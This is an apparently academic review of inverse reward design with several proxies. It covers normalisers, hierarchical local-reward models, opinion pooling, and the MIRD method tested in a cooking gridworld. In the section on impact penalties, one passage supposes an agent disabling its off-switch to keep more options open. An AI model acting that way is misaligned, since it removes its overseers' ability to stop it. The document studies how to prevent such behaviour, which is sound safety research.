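$$P(\tilde\theta \mid \theta, M_{1:N}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\sum_{i}\theta\cdot F(\tilde\theta, M_i)\big)}{\int \exp\big(\beta\sum_{i}\theta\cdot F(\tilde\theta', M_i)\big)\,d\tilde\theta'}.$$

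(He and Dragan write only the numerator, with a proportionality sign, and estimate the normaliser from samples.)

When Ratner and colleagues applied IRD to joint design, they instead multiplied the ordinary likelihoods for the $N$ environments, with the same proxy in each. Their numerator is identical to the one above. Their denominator is the product of $N$ separate normalisers, which we can expand:

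$$\prod_{i} Z(\theta, M_i) = \int\!\cdots\!\int \exp\Big(\beta\sum_{i}\theta\cdot F(\tilde\theta'_i, M_i)\Big)\,d\tilde\theta'_1\cdots d\tilde\theta'_N.$$

This integral runs over lists of proxies that can contain a different proxy for each environment. But the designer had to write one proxy for all the environments, so the separate normalisers compare her choice with combinations of behaviour that she may have been unable to produce.

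The first yard has a six-cell dirt route and a four-cell grass route. A second yard has a ten-cell dirt route and a four-cell grass route. A dirt cell always costs 1. Suppose the designer's software lets her choose between only two proxies, one with a cost of 10 for a grass cell and one with a cost of 1. The robot takes the dirt route in both yards under the first proxy and the grass route in both under the second. She picks the first. The Problem is to infer whether her true cost for a grass cell is 3 or 2.

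If the cost is 3, the dirt route is better in both yards. If the cost is 2, the dirt route is better by 2 in the first yard and the grass route is better by 2 in the second. Each proxy then has a total return of −16, so she would pick either with probability one half. Her choice can therefore favour a cost of 3 by at most 2 to 1, and with $\beta = 2$ the single normaliser gives almost exactly that. The separate normalisers give 56 to 1, because they count her not sending the robot over the grass in the second yard as evidence against the lower cost, even though neither proxy would have done that without also sending it over the grass in the first.

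If the software also offers a proxy that charges 2, she can get the dirt route in one yard and the grass route in the other. Turning it down is real evidence that her cost isn't 2, and both methods register it:

| Grass costs the designer can choose from | Odds of 3 over 2, single normaliser | Odds of 3 over 2, separate normalisers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 10 | 2 to 1 | 56 to 1 |
| 1, 2 or 10 | 56 to 1 | 107 to 1 |

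If each yard had its own designer, all with the same true reward and no contact with each other, the separate normalisers would give the probability that they all write the observed proxy. The single normaliser would give the probability that they write it given that they all write the same one. With two proxies to choose from, designers whose true cost is 3 would agree 98% of the time, and designers whose true cost is 2 only 3.5% of the time. Ratner and colleagues' formula counts this difference as evidence, although agreement was guaranteed because only one proxy was written.

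The distinction matters most when the designer can't express what she wants. Mindermann and colleagues point out that the space of true rewards need not be the same as the space of proxies. If the true reward is itself available as a proxy, one proxy can produce the best behaviour everywhere. For a very large $\beta$, both likelihoods are then constant inside the intersection of the feasible sets and zero outside it, so they lead to the same posterior. Participants in the grid-world study set a weight for every terrain, so the choice of normaliser probably changed those results only a little.

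The single normaliser also makes no difference when the designer writes a separate proxy for each environment. She can choose any list of proxies, so the normaliser has to cover all lists, and it splits into one factor per environment. Scoring a freely chosen list by its total true return therefore gives exactly the product rule. This means an agent has to know how the proxies were designed, and He and Dragan provide one update for a proxy that covers the whole set of environments and another for a proxy written only for the newest one.

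### How careful is a designer with many environments?

The summed return grows with the number of environments, so for a fixed $\beta$ the designer makes fewer mistakes as the set gets larger. That seems reasonable if each environment shows her something new, but otherwise it overstates the evidence. For five identical yards, the product rule gave odds above 500 to 1, while judging one proxy on the summed return gives 149 to 1. Dividing $\beta$ by the number of yards, so that she responds to the average return, gives 3.5 to 1, the same as for one yard. This is the sensible answer for identical yards, but with five very different ones, averaging would discard much of the information in her choice.

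He and Dragan encountered this in their simulations. With several environments, their simulated designer's proxies quickly approached the true reward, so they kept her noisy by setting her $\beta$ to 0.1 divided by the number of environments. The agent still assumed a $\beta$ of 1. With five environments, the value the agent assumed was fifty times the designer's actual $\beta$.

Revisions raise a similar problem. He and Dragan treat each new proxy as independent of the earlier ones given the true reward, and multiply its likelihood into the current belief. But in the joint version, each revision covers all the old environments plus a new one, so the first environment counts again in every round, even if the designer only adjusted one weight slightly to fix behaviour in the newest environment.

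For each sampled proxy, the agent has to plan in every environment and add up the returns before taking the exponential. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also plan anew for every candidate true reward. He and Dragan avoid this by adding a term to the normaliser for the observed proxy's behaviour, which the agent has already computed. The normaliser then always contains the numerator, but its estimate can still be too small if the sample misses behaviour better than the observed proxy's.

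### Letting the intended reward vary between environments

Some designers want different things in different environments. Someone designing rewards for a delivery robot might accept a noisy route through a warehouse but insist on a quiet one through a hospital ward at night. If the features include noise but not whether people nearby are asleep, no single weight on noise is right for both buildings. Because the product rule assumes the same true reward in both, it must treat the difference between her two proxies as a mistake.

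A local-reward model gives each environment its own intended reward $\theta_i$, which varies around a shared reward $\theta$. A simple version uses a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and a standard deviation of $\tau$ for every weight. The proxy is then direct evidence about $\theta_i$, and evidence about $\theta$ only through $\theta_i$:

$$P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, \tau, M_i) = \int P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta_i, M_i)\;p(\theta_i \mid \theta, \tau)\,d\theta_i.$$

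The first factor in the integral is the usual IRD likelihood, with the local reward in place of the true one. The integral averages this likelihood over the local rewards the designer might have had in mind for that environment, with more weight on those close to $\theta$.

If $\tau$ has a known value, the agent still multiplies one likelihood per environment, and each is just a blurred version of the original. The environments become linked when $\tau$ is uncertain too:

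$$P(\theta, \tau \mid \tilde\theta_{1:N}, M_{1:N}) \propto P(\theta)\,P(\tau)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, \tau, M_i).$$

The more the proxies conflict, the larger $\tau$ is likely to be, and the less sure the agent is of the shared reward. This is probably the best argument for the model, because a product of normal likelihoods with fixed widths gives a posterior of the same width however far apart the proxies are.

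The model also changes what the agent believes about a new environment, which has its own local reward. Even an agent that knew $\theta$ exactly would remain uncertain by $\tau$ about each weight in that local reward. The proxies still provide no evidence about the weight of an unseen feature such as lava, as long as the model lets each weight vary independently of the others.

As the amount of local variation, $\tau$, goes to zero, $\theta_i$ must equal $\theta$, so the integral becomes $P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, M_i)$ and the model reduces to the product rule. As $\tau$ grows without limit, the distribution of $\theta_i$ becomes so broad that its centre no longer matters. The integral then has the same value for every $\theta$, so the agent's belief about the shared reward stays at the prior. The agent can still learn something about $\theta_1$ from the first proxy, but this doesn't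 help it in the second environment or in a new one.

### Designer error or a real difference?

Everything between these extremes depends on $\tau$, and a few proxies say very little about it. Suppose, as a simplification, that each proxy implies some cost for grass, $x_i$. It differs from what the designer wanted in that environment by an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and what she wanted there differs from the shared cost $g$ by local variation with standard deviation $\tau$. If both are normal and independent,

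$$x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(g,\ \sigma^2 + \tau^2).$$

If the designer writes one proxy in each environment, the distribution of proxies depends only on the sum of the two variances. A careless designer with one objective can therefore produce the same distribution as a careful designer with many local objectives, and adding environments cannot distinguish them.

The two explanations lead to very different predictions. Suppose the implied costs have a standard deviation of 2 steps. If all of that is error, then after enough environments the agent can predict the grass cost in the next one almost exactly. If all of it is real variation, the agent will still be uncertain by 2 steps after a thousand environments. In environments the designer has already seen, the agent should correct the implied cost if the variation is error and keep it if the variation is real.

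Even the total is hard to estimate from the few environments people usually work with. A 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the sample value for five normally distributed values, and from about 0.5 to 6.3 times for three.

The IRD likelihood contains more information than this simplified model, because it makes the designer less likely to choose a proxy that loses a lot of reward than one that loses a little. If her kitchen proxy causes behaviour that would be terrible under the shared reward, the agent can infer that she probably wanted something else in the kitchen. But the strength of this inference depends on $\beta$. If $\beta$ is lower, large mistakes are more likely, and the same proxy could be one of them. An agent that knows neither $\beta$ nor $\tau$ therefore relies heavily on its priors for both.

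More proxies for the same environment would help. If the designer wrote a second proxy for the kitchen without looking at the first, the two would differ only because of her errors, since the local reward is the same. But if she remembers her old settings, the two proxies will agree however wrong they are, and the agent will conclude that she hardly makes mistakes.

### Published relatives of the local-reward model

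There appears to be no published version of this model for designed proxies, but Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) built the same kind of hierarchy for demonstrations in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*. They assume that the reward for each task comes from a shared but unknown distribution, and put a prior on that distribution. Their model also covers several experts who attempt the same task with different preferences, so an analogous model for proxies could describe a team of designers.

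In one experiment, they generated random tasks and gave the learner a single 50-step demonstration of each. The hierarchical model did better as the number of tasks grew. A model that assumed one common reward slowly got worse, because each new task added a demonstration that didn't fit that assumption. The test favoured the hierarchical model, since the experimenters had generated the task rewards from a hierarchy. The result shows that ignoring local variation makes inference worse when such variation exists, but it is little evidence of whether real intentions vary like this.

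*Multi-task Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Gleave and Habryka, is closer to the normal model above. It fits separate weights $\theta_i$ to the demonstrations for each task and adds a penalty of $\lambda\|\theta_i - \bar\theta\|^2$ for differing from the average $\bar\theta$ over all tasks. This is equivalent to a normal prior on $\theta_i$ with variance $1/(2\lambda)$, so choosing $\lambda$ amounts to assuming a value of $\tau$. The method gives a single estimate for each task rather than a distribution, and it recomputes the average as the estimates change. Gleave and Habryka also note that if the rewards are unrelated, no method can do better than learning each task separately, which is again the limit of unlimited variation.

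A full Bayesian treatment takes a lot of computation. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020), by Arora, Banerjee and Doshi, calls inference in Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's model intractable even for toy problems, though Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf did get approximate results by sampling. A version for designed proxies would be harder still, because the agent would have to compute the normaliser over proxies for every local reward $\theta_i$ it considers.

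### When the agent knows the local part

The ambiguity between error and local variation disappears if someone tells the agent how the environments differ. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits the reward for each task into $\theta + R_i$. The agent knows $R_i$, which is specific to the task, and has to learn $\theta$, which stays the same across tasks. For a self-driving car, $R_i$ might reward parallel parking, while $\theta$ covers courtesy to pedestrians and other drivers. A car that optimised only $R_i$ could block in other cars when it parked.

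Amin and colleagues assume that the human always demonstrates optimal behaviour, and they study two situations. In one, the agent chooses the tasks, so it can learn $\theta$ by binary search. It sets up an environment where the human, in each state, either stays or leaves for a reference state with zero reward. If she stays, $\theta$ plus the known task reward is at least zero in that state. The agent then adjusts the task reward and repeats the test, halving the range of possible values each time. It does this for all states at once, so seven tasks are enough to find every value to within 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, however many states there are.

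In the other situation, the tasks arrive in any order, even the worst possible one. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of candidate values for $\theta$ and acts as if its centre were the true value. Whenever the agent's behaviour earns the human less than the best possible reward by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$, she demonstrates what she wanted. The agent then discards the half of the ellipsoid that is inconsistent with her demonstration and draws a new ellipsoid around the rest. With $d$ unknown weights, it makes at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$ mistakes, and no algorithm can guarantee fewer than the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$.

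This bound limits how often the agent errs but doesn't guarantee that it ever identifies $\theta$. For example, if the same task comes up every day, the agent can copy the first demonstration forever and learn nothing more. If the environment is fixed, the agent can't learn the weight of an unseen feature even if it can choose any task reward.

The split applies easily to designed proxies. If the agent knows $R_i$, it can replace $\theta$ with $\theta + R_i$ in the IRD likelihood for environment $i$ and multiply the likelihoods as before. The assumption of perfect behaviour does not carry over. A single suboptimal demonstration can make Amin and colleagues' algorithm discard the half of the ellipsoid that contains the true $\theta$, whereas an IRD agent with a finite $\beta$ would only lower that half's probability.

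In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) apply the same split to larger problems. They call the shared part the common-sense reward and learn it with a neural network from demonstrations on Meta-World, a set of manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm. They test two simple shared rewards, one for moving the arm at a target speed and one for keeping the commands sent to it at a target size.

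With demonstrations of a single task, the arm learned to move at the right speed during training, but a new arm trained from scratch on the learned reward did not, even on the same task. The correlation between the learned and true shared rewards was just 0.18. When Glazer and colleagues varied the target positions within one task, the learned reward transferred to new positions, where arms moved at 82% to 93% of the intended speed. On other tasks, they reached only 20% to 50% of the intended speed.

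Training on several tasks together raised the correlation to 0.88 on a task that the learner had never seen. On that task, a new arm reached a speed of 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the expert and 0.32 for an arm trained on the task reward alone. This supports the idea that evidence from varied environments separates what they share from what is incidental to each.

Glazer and colleagues also tried a baseline that learned the whole reward for each task without splitting it into shared and task-specific parts. It completed the unseen task about two thirds of the time, while their own method almost always succeeded. However, only their method received the task reward as an input, so the comparison mostly shows how useful it is to know the task reward. They also made the shared reward identical in every task, so their results can't show how well the method works when that reward varies a little.

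### One reward and several kinds of feedback

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers a single reward from several types of feedback. These are demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, ratings, and stops, where a supervisor interrupts the agent because it has done badly for too long. Each type has its own likelihood. A neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each state and action, and is trained on all the feedback at once.

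Baur and colleagues learn from four types of feedback jointly, but they assume, as the product rule does, that the types are conditionally independent given the reward, so the likelihoods multiply. Designed proxies are not among the four types. Someone could add them, since the method accepts any feedback with a likelihood, but would first have to estimate the normaliser by planning with a sample of alternative proxies.

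The results are relevant here because they compare joint inference with combining separate answers afterwards. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward, averaging separately learned rewards scored between 47 and 94 in four simulated environments. The joint method scored between 93 and 100. Baur and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in scale between the separate rewards, and to information that only becomes useful in combination. (Some of the benefit of using several types of feedback is simply more data. When they held the total amount fixed, one informative type often beat a mix in the grid worlds.)

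They also corrupted the feedback without telling the agent. When comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted, an agent that used all four types of feedback kept at least 90% of its performance in the two grid worlds they report in most detail, while agents that relied only on the corrupted type kept between 22% and 79%. Corrupted demonstrations reduced the agent with all four types to between 38% and 50%, about as low as when all four were corrupted. The other feedback could therefore make up for corruption in any one type except demonstrations, about which the agent was overconfident. The feedback in all these tests was simulated, and its errors were much simpler than those of a person who repeatedly forgets the same feature.

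## Keeping a broader distribution when proxies disagree

Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue against multiplying the evidence from conflicting sources. In their example, Alice tells her household robot that she wants avocado toast, but she has almost always chosen cake over it in the past. A method that learns from what people say would confidently infer that she prefers toast, while one that learns from what people choose would be just as confident that she prefers cake. Perhaps Alice only asked for toast to impress her friends, or perhaps she wants to eat healthily and keeps giving in to temptation. Either way, at least one of the methods has a wrong model of Alice, and the robot doesn't know which.

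Suppose the first method gives toast a probability of 99%, pasta 1% and cake one in a million, and the second method gives the same numbers with cake and toast swapped. With a flat prior, the product rule puts 98% on pasta. That is correct if both models are correct, because each has all but ruled out one of the other dishes. But if one model is wrong, the robot is confident in an answer to which both methods gave only 1%. Two such results should almost never occur together if both models are correct, so seeing them together is a warning sign. The robot loses that warning when it rescales the tiny products to sum to one.

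A better model of the designer could resolve the conflict, and the local-reward model is one attempt. Krasheninnikov and colleagues agree that more realistic models of people help, but they think a perfect one is very hard to get. They would rather have the robot use a broad distribution that covers both the toast and the cake. The robot then has a reason to ask Alice before it uses up the ingredients, which it wouldn't have if it were sure about the pasta.

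### Linear and logarithmic pools

Statisticians call the general problem opinion pooling. Several experts each have a probability distribution, and someone needs to turn these into one. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, surveyed the classic solutions. In our case the "experts" are the separate posteriors $P_1, \dots, P_N$ that the agent infers from each proxy alone. Each gets a weight $w_i \geq 0$, and the weights sum to one. The linear pool is the weighted average of the posteriors, and the logarithmic pool is their weighted geometric average, rescaled so that it sums to one:

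$$P_{\text{lin}}(\theta) = \sum_{i} w_i P_i(\theta), \qquad P_{\log}(\theta) \propto \prod_{i} P_i(\theta)^{w_i}.$$

The equal mixture in the grass and mud example was a linear pool. The logarithmic pool looks more like the product rule, which adds up the experts' evidence, but it averages that evidence because its weights sum to one. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) mentions this averaging interpretation. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool still puts 83% on pasta in Alice's case, whereas the linear pool puts 1% on it. So the logarithmic pool gives little protection against a confident source that is wrong.

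According to *LLM-Prior* (2025), an advantage of the logarithmic pool is that it is the only pool that always combines log-concave distributions (a class of distributions with a single peak) into another log-concave distribution. This is arguably a drawback for an agent with two conflicting proxies, because the single peak can lie between the peaks of the two source distributions, where neither put much probability. A linear pool can keep both peaks.

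If all the posteriors are identical, both pools return that same posterior. Unlike the other pool, a linear pool also computes the probability of an event only from the probabilities that the posteriors give to that event, so the agent can pool its beliefs about grass without using its beliefs about mud. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, review proofs from around 1980 that linear pools are the only rules with both properties when there are more than two possibilities.

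The logarithmic pool has a different property, external Bayesianity. If all the sources interpret new evidence in the same way, the result is the same whether they update before the agent pools or the agent pools and then updates. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain regularity conditions no other pooling formula has this property. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that a formula can't combine it with the linear pool's consistency across events unless it follows one source and ignores the rest.

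These properties are less attractive when one of the sources may be wrong. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes someone who asks two professors about Richard Nixon and, because many professors seem eccentric, also asks whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. A professor who takes that possibility seriously should lose credibility on the other questions too. A linear pool with fixed weights does not make this adjustment, because it treats each question separately. Similarly, if a proxy implies that the designer wants her glasses broken, the agent has a reason to doubt that proxy's other weights.

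External Bayesianity concerns evidence that all the sources share. According to *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016), it does not apply when each source brings its own data, and proxies from different environments are separate data. It could matter later, when the robot asks Alice a question and she answers. The linear pool is not externally Bayesian, but that is useful here. If the robot pools first and then updates on her answer, each source's weight changes from $w_i$ to a value proportional to $w_i m_i$, where $m_i$ is the probability that source $i$ gave to the answer. The robot therefore learns to trust the source that predicted her answer better.

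### When multiplying is right

Dietrich and List argue that the choice between geometric averaging and multiplication depends on where the sources' information comes from. Averaging is reasonable when everyone has seen the same evidence but interprets it differently, and unreasonable when everyone has private evidence. Suppose each member of a climate panel starts with a low probability for some event, then raises it to 0.9 after seeing evidence the others haven't. The panel as a whole has more evidence than any one member, so its probability should be above 0.9, but averaging leaves it at 0.9.

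For private evidence, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the $N$ posteriors and dividing by the shared prior $N-1$ times, which is the product rule. That rule gave odds of 12.5 to 1 for the two identical yards. With a flat prior, either pool would instead leave the odds at 3.5 to 1, which is the right answer if the second proxy was a copy. Dietrich and List note that their argument for multiplying fails if the private evidence is correlated.

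They also conclude that linear pooling is defensible as a fair procedure for a group but not as a way to get at the truth. That seems too harsh for an agent with conflicting proxies. Suppose exactly one of the sources is right, and the others carry no information about the true reward. Then the correct posterior is a linear pool that weights each source by the probability that it is the right one. Genest and Schervish (*Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, 1985) derive a linear pool from Bayes' theorem in another way, for a decision maker who specifies only the average probabilities she expects to hear from the experts and wants her formula to be consistent. When they assume the experts are conditionally independent, they get a product.

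### What the agent needs the distribution for

A pool averages probabilities without accounting for how the agent will use the result. Krasheninnikov and colleagues start from the agent's task instead. Their robot has to earn reward now, learn more about the true reward, and keep its options open until it has learned more. It should be able to act before settling every question, so that it doesn't have to find out how to paint the walls before baking a cake.

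To keep options open, they adapt an impact penalty from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. Write $Q_R(s,a)$ for the highest return the agent can still get under the reward $R$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ for doing nothing. Turner and colleagues give the agent a set of auxiliary rewards $R_i$ and penalise each action by

$$\sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

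They scale this sum, multiply it by a weight $\lambda$ and subtract it from the task reward. Breaking a vase, for example, gets a penalty because it lowers the achievable return for every reward that involves the vase. The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble the true one. In small gridworlds, five randomly generated rewards were enough to prevent side effects.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues make three changes. They average over rewards $\theta$ from the combined distribution instead of using random ones. They count only losses, following *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), because they don't mind if the agent becomes better able to pursue a reward. And they apply the penalty when the agent picks an action, not in the reward with which it plans:

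$$\text{Impact}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\max\big(Q_\theta(s,\varnothing) - Q_\theta(s,a),\ 0\big)\big], \qquad \pi(s) = \arg\max_a\big(Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\text{Impact}(s,a)\big).$$

The original penalty makes an agent avoid any plan that ends in a large impact, whereas this one lets it start such a plan and stop just before the irreversible step, which would be a good time to ask Alice.

However, a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch, which makes it better able to pursue most rewards. Turner and colleagues therefore penalised gains as well. In both versions, the designer must also use judgement to choose the weight $\lambda$. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust it during operation, with guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

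### Four desiderata

Krasheninnikov and colleagues derive four desired properties of the distribution from these uses. They consider two input rewards, $\tilde\theta_1$ and $\tilde\theta_2$, which a designer may have written or an algorithm may have inferred.

The first property protects against errors in individual weights. Suppose each weight has a small chance of being wrong, independently in the two inputs. Then where the inputs differ, one of them is probably right, so the distribution should include every reward that takes each weight from one input or the other. If the inputs differ on $m$ features, there are $2^m$ such rewards. This protects only weakly against a designer who forgets the same feature both times, because both inputs then have the same wrong weight.

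The second is that the distribution should include intermediate trade-offs between features. Suppose Alice's assistant can book four flights, which cost \$1, \$2, \$6 and \$9 and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours. She says she wants the shortest flight, which gives the weights (−1, −9) on price and duration, but she has usually bought cheap ones, which gives (−9, −1). The \$9 flight is best under the first weights and the \$1 flight under the second. But the \$2 flight is best if she values an hour at between \$0.25 and \$1.33, and the \$6 flight is best if she values it at between \$1.33 and \$3. An assistant that considers only the two extremes would never ask her about these other flights.

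The third property, informativeness, keeps the agent from being so uncertain that it does nothing. In its strong version, if both inputs lead to the same expected total for some feature, every reward in the distribution must lead to that total too. For example, if both inputs make the robot wash dishes with soap, it shouldn't have to ask whether to use soap. The medium version applies only if the inputs lead to the same totals for all features, and the weak version only if all the recombinations also lead to those totals. Informativeness is harmful if both inputs lead to the same bad behavior.

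Finally, the distribution should balance behaviour, so that rewards drawn from it lead to the first input's behaviour about as often as to the second's. Otherwise the impact penalty protects one option much more than the other.

### How MIRD draws a reward

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) is Krasheninnikov and colleagues' own method. To draw one reward from its distribution, the agent does the following:

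1. It draws a mixing weight $b$ between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution.
2. It simulates a set of trajectories in the training environment. For each trajectory, it optimises $\tilde\theta_1$ with probability $b$ and $\tilde\theta_2$ with probability $1-b$.
3. It treats the whole set as demonstrations by one person with one reward, and fits that reward by maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

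It repeats all three steps for each additional sample. The simulated agent in step 2 is noisy, like the one in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model. A rationality parameter $k$ controls the noise, and the fit in step 3 uses the same $k$.

In the experiments, both parameters of the Beta distribution are 0.5, which favours values near 0 and 1. About 41% of draws are below 0.1 or above 0.9, so many samples largely reproduce one input, while others mix the two.

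MIRD keeps IRD's assumption that each input produces nearly optimal behaviour in the training environment, but allows the two inputs to be right about different rewards, much like the local rewards of the joint model. Despite its name, it doesn't use the IRD likelihood, and it doesn't compute how probable it is that a designer with a given true reward would have written both inputs. Its procedure defines the distribution directly, so conflicting inputs can't produce the tiny products that cause trouble for Bayes' rule.

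It also takes a lot of computation, since each sample requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that this could make it impractical in realistic environments.

### Two theorems about MIRD

Theorem 1 states that every reward $\theta$ in the MIRD distribution leads to a mixture of the two inputs' behaviours. For some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$F(\theta, M) = \alpha F(\tilde\theta_1, M) + (1-\alpha) F(\tilde\theta_2, M).$$

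The proof has two steps. A fraction of the simulated trajectories comes from the first input and the rest from the second, so the average feature totals of the whole set are a mixture of the two inputs' feature expectations. And maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward whose feature expectations match those of the demonstrations. (The first step is only approximately true for a finite set of trajectories, because sample averages differ a little from expectations. The proof treats them as equal.)

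MIRD is informative in the strong sense because, if both inputs lead to the same total for a feature, any mixture of them does too. With equal Beta parameters, the distribution favours neither input, so it is also balanced.

An agent that follows a reward $\theta$ from the distribution has a true return of $\theta^{\text{true}} \cdot F(\theta, M)$. By Theorem 2, the lowest true return from any such reward equals the lower of the two inputs' true returns. Because the return is linear in the feature expectations, Theorem 1 implies that the agent's return is a weighted average of the two inputs' returns, so it can't be below the lower one.

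Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this the best possible regret bound for this setting. But an average also can't exceed the higher return. Suppose an hour is worth \$1 to Alice. The \$1 and \$9 flights then each cost her \$10 in total, while the \$2 flight costs her only \$7. MIRD guarantees that she loses no more than \$10, but she also never does better, because each input reward leads to either the \$1 or the \$9 flight. The theorem also assumes that the agent follows one reward from the distribution. The agent in Ratner and colleagues' studies instead plans with the average of the samples, which may lie outside the distribution.

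### A variant that recombines features

MIRD lacks the first two properties. It never simulates the recombined rewards, and it misses intermediate trade-offs if the inputs conflict on more than one feature. MIRD independent features (MIRD-IF) changes only the simulation step, so that the agent draws each trajectory's reward from all the recombinations instead of just the two inputs. On the flight list, this adds the weights (−1, −1) and (−9, −9), and the agent picks the \$2 flight under both.

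The wider set weakens the guarantee, because the true return can now be as low as the return under the worst recombination, which may be lower than under either input. The number of recombinations also doubles with every feature on which the inputs differ, so ten such features give 1,024 rewards.

### Simpler rules for comparison

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare MIRD and MIRD-IF with five simpler rules that combine the weights directly. The additive rule uses a single reward, $\tilde\theta_1 + \alpha\tilde\theta_2$, with no uncertainty. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) had used this rule in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* to correct a reward that left something out. Their robot infers what Alice cared about from the state of a room where she has been living, then adds the inferred reward to the specified one. For example, an intact vase in the middle of the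 room suggests that she avoided breaking it.

The additive rule can't supply a penalty that is missing from both rewards. In another of Shah and colleagues' rooms, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so finding it intact was almost no evidence about her preferences. The inferred weight was close to zero, and the robot broke the vase.

The Gaussian rule assumes that each input is the true reward with normal noise added to every weight. It is a product rule applied to the written weights instead of the behaviour they cause. With a flat prior and noise of standard deviation 1 in both inputs, the posterior for each weight is a normal distribution around the average of the two inputs, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$. This standard deviation is the same whether or not the inputs agree.

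The convex rule draws a random weighted average of the two input vectors. A wider version averages over all the recombinations, and the uniform-points rule picks one recombination at random. The table shows what Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude about each rule:

| Rule | Strongest version of informativeness | Includes recombinations | Includes intermediate trade-offs | Balanced behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
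| Additive | medium | no | no | no |
| Gaussian | none | yes | yes | no |
| Convex, two inputs | medium | no | no | roughly |
| Convex, all recombinations | weak | yes | yes | roughly |
| Uniform points | weak | yes | no | yes |
| MIRD | strong | no | no | yes |
| MIRD-IF | weak | yes | yes | yes |

The additive and convex rules fail the strong version because a compromise between rewards can cause behaviour that neither reward would cause alone. Suppose two input rewards rank different states highest, but both states share a feature. A third state that lacks this feature and ranks second under both rewards can still rank highest under their sum.

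No rule can have every property. Suppose neither input would make the robot cook pasta, but one recombination of them would. Strong informativeness excludes that recombination from the distribution, but the first property requires including it.

### Flour, dough and cake

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the rules in a gridworld called Cooking, with five random seeds. The robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or avocado toast. None of these steps can be undone. The features count the jars of flour, pieces of dough, cakes, toasts and servings of pasta. In each test the robot combines two rewards using one of the rules, then acts under the impact penalty, usually with $\lambda = 1$.

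In the first test, one input has weights of 3 for cake, 0 for toast and 1 for pasta, and the other has 0 for cake, 3 for toast and 1 for pasta. One recombination takes the 0 for toast from the first input and the 0 for cake from the second, which makes pasta the best dish. The four rules that include recombinations therefore give pasta some probability, and the robot saves the flour when it uses any of them.

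With MIRD, the robot makes dough. Every simulated trajectory ends in cake or toast, so no fitted reward favours pasta and the robot does not keep that option open. The convex rule for two inputs has the same result, because in any average of the inputs either cake or toast has a weight of at least 1.5, compared with 1 for pasta. The additive rule leaves no uncertainty about the reward, so the robot goes on to make cake or toast.

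Whether the robot succeeds by saving the flour depends on the desideratum. It should save the flour if the aim is robustness to errors in individual weights, because the high weights on cake and toast may each be mistakes. If the aim is strong informativeness, it should make dough, because both inputs lead to a dish made from dough and neither leads to pasta. Krasheninnikov and colleagues score the same setup both ways, with opposite results. The experiment therefore confirms that the rules have the properties in the table, but it can't show which behaviour Alice would prefer, because that depends on how designers go wrong in practice and the test had no human designers.

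In another test, both inputs favour cake. The experimenters wrote one, which gives cake a weight of 1. The robot inferred the other from the cake already in the kitchen, using Shah and colleagues' method, and this input gives cake a weight of about 0.1. Every rule except the Gaussian one led the robot to bake another cake. The Gaussian rule's posterior for the weight of cake has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves a 22% chance that Alice dislikes cake.

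A rough calculation shows why 22% is enough to stop the robot. The robot gets reward for a cake at every step while the cake exists, so with the discount factor of 0.98 that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used, a permanent cake adds about 50 times its weight to the total reward. Averaged over the posterior, the possible harm from an unwanted cake is about 0.09 per step, or 4.4 in total. Waiting one more step reduces the reward by only about 0.55, so the robot waits and makes the same comparison at the next step.

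Assuming less noise would solve this problem but create another. With a noise of 0.1 in each input, the posterior would almost rule out a dislike of cake, and the robot would bake. But in the flour test, where cake and toast have a mean weight of 1.5 and pasta has 1, the posterior would also almost rule out a preference for pasta, and the robot would no longer save the flour. If the width of the posterior stays the same however much the proxies disagree, it will be too large for one test or too small for the other.

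The last test used one input with a weight of 1 for toast and another with a weight between 0.01 and 0.7 for cake. The robot should make dough and stop, since it can't tell which dish Alice wants. The additive rule always led it to make toast. With the convex rule for two inputs, a weight of 0.1 for cake means that only about 20% of the random averages rank cake above toast, so toast usually dominates. MIRD is less sensitive to such differences in scale because it mixes behaviours, and even a small reward for cake can make the simulated robot bake one. Across a range of values of $\lambda$, MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to let the reward for toast overwhelm the one for cake.

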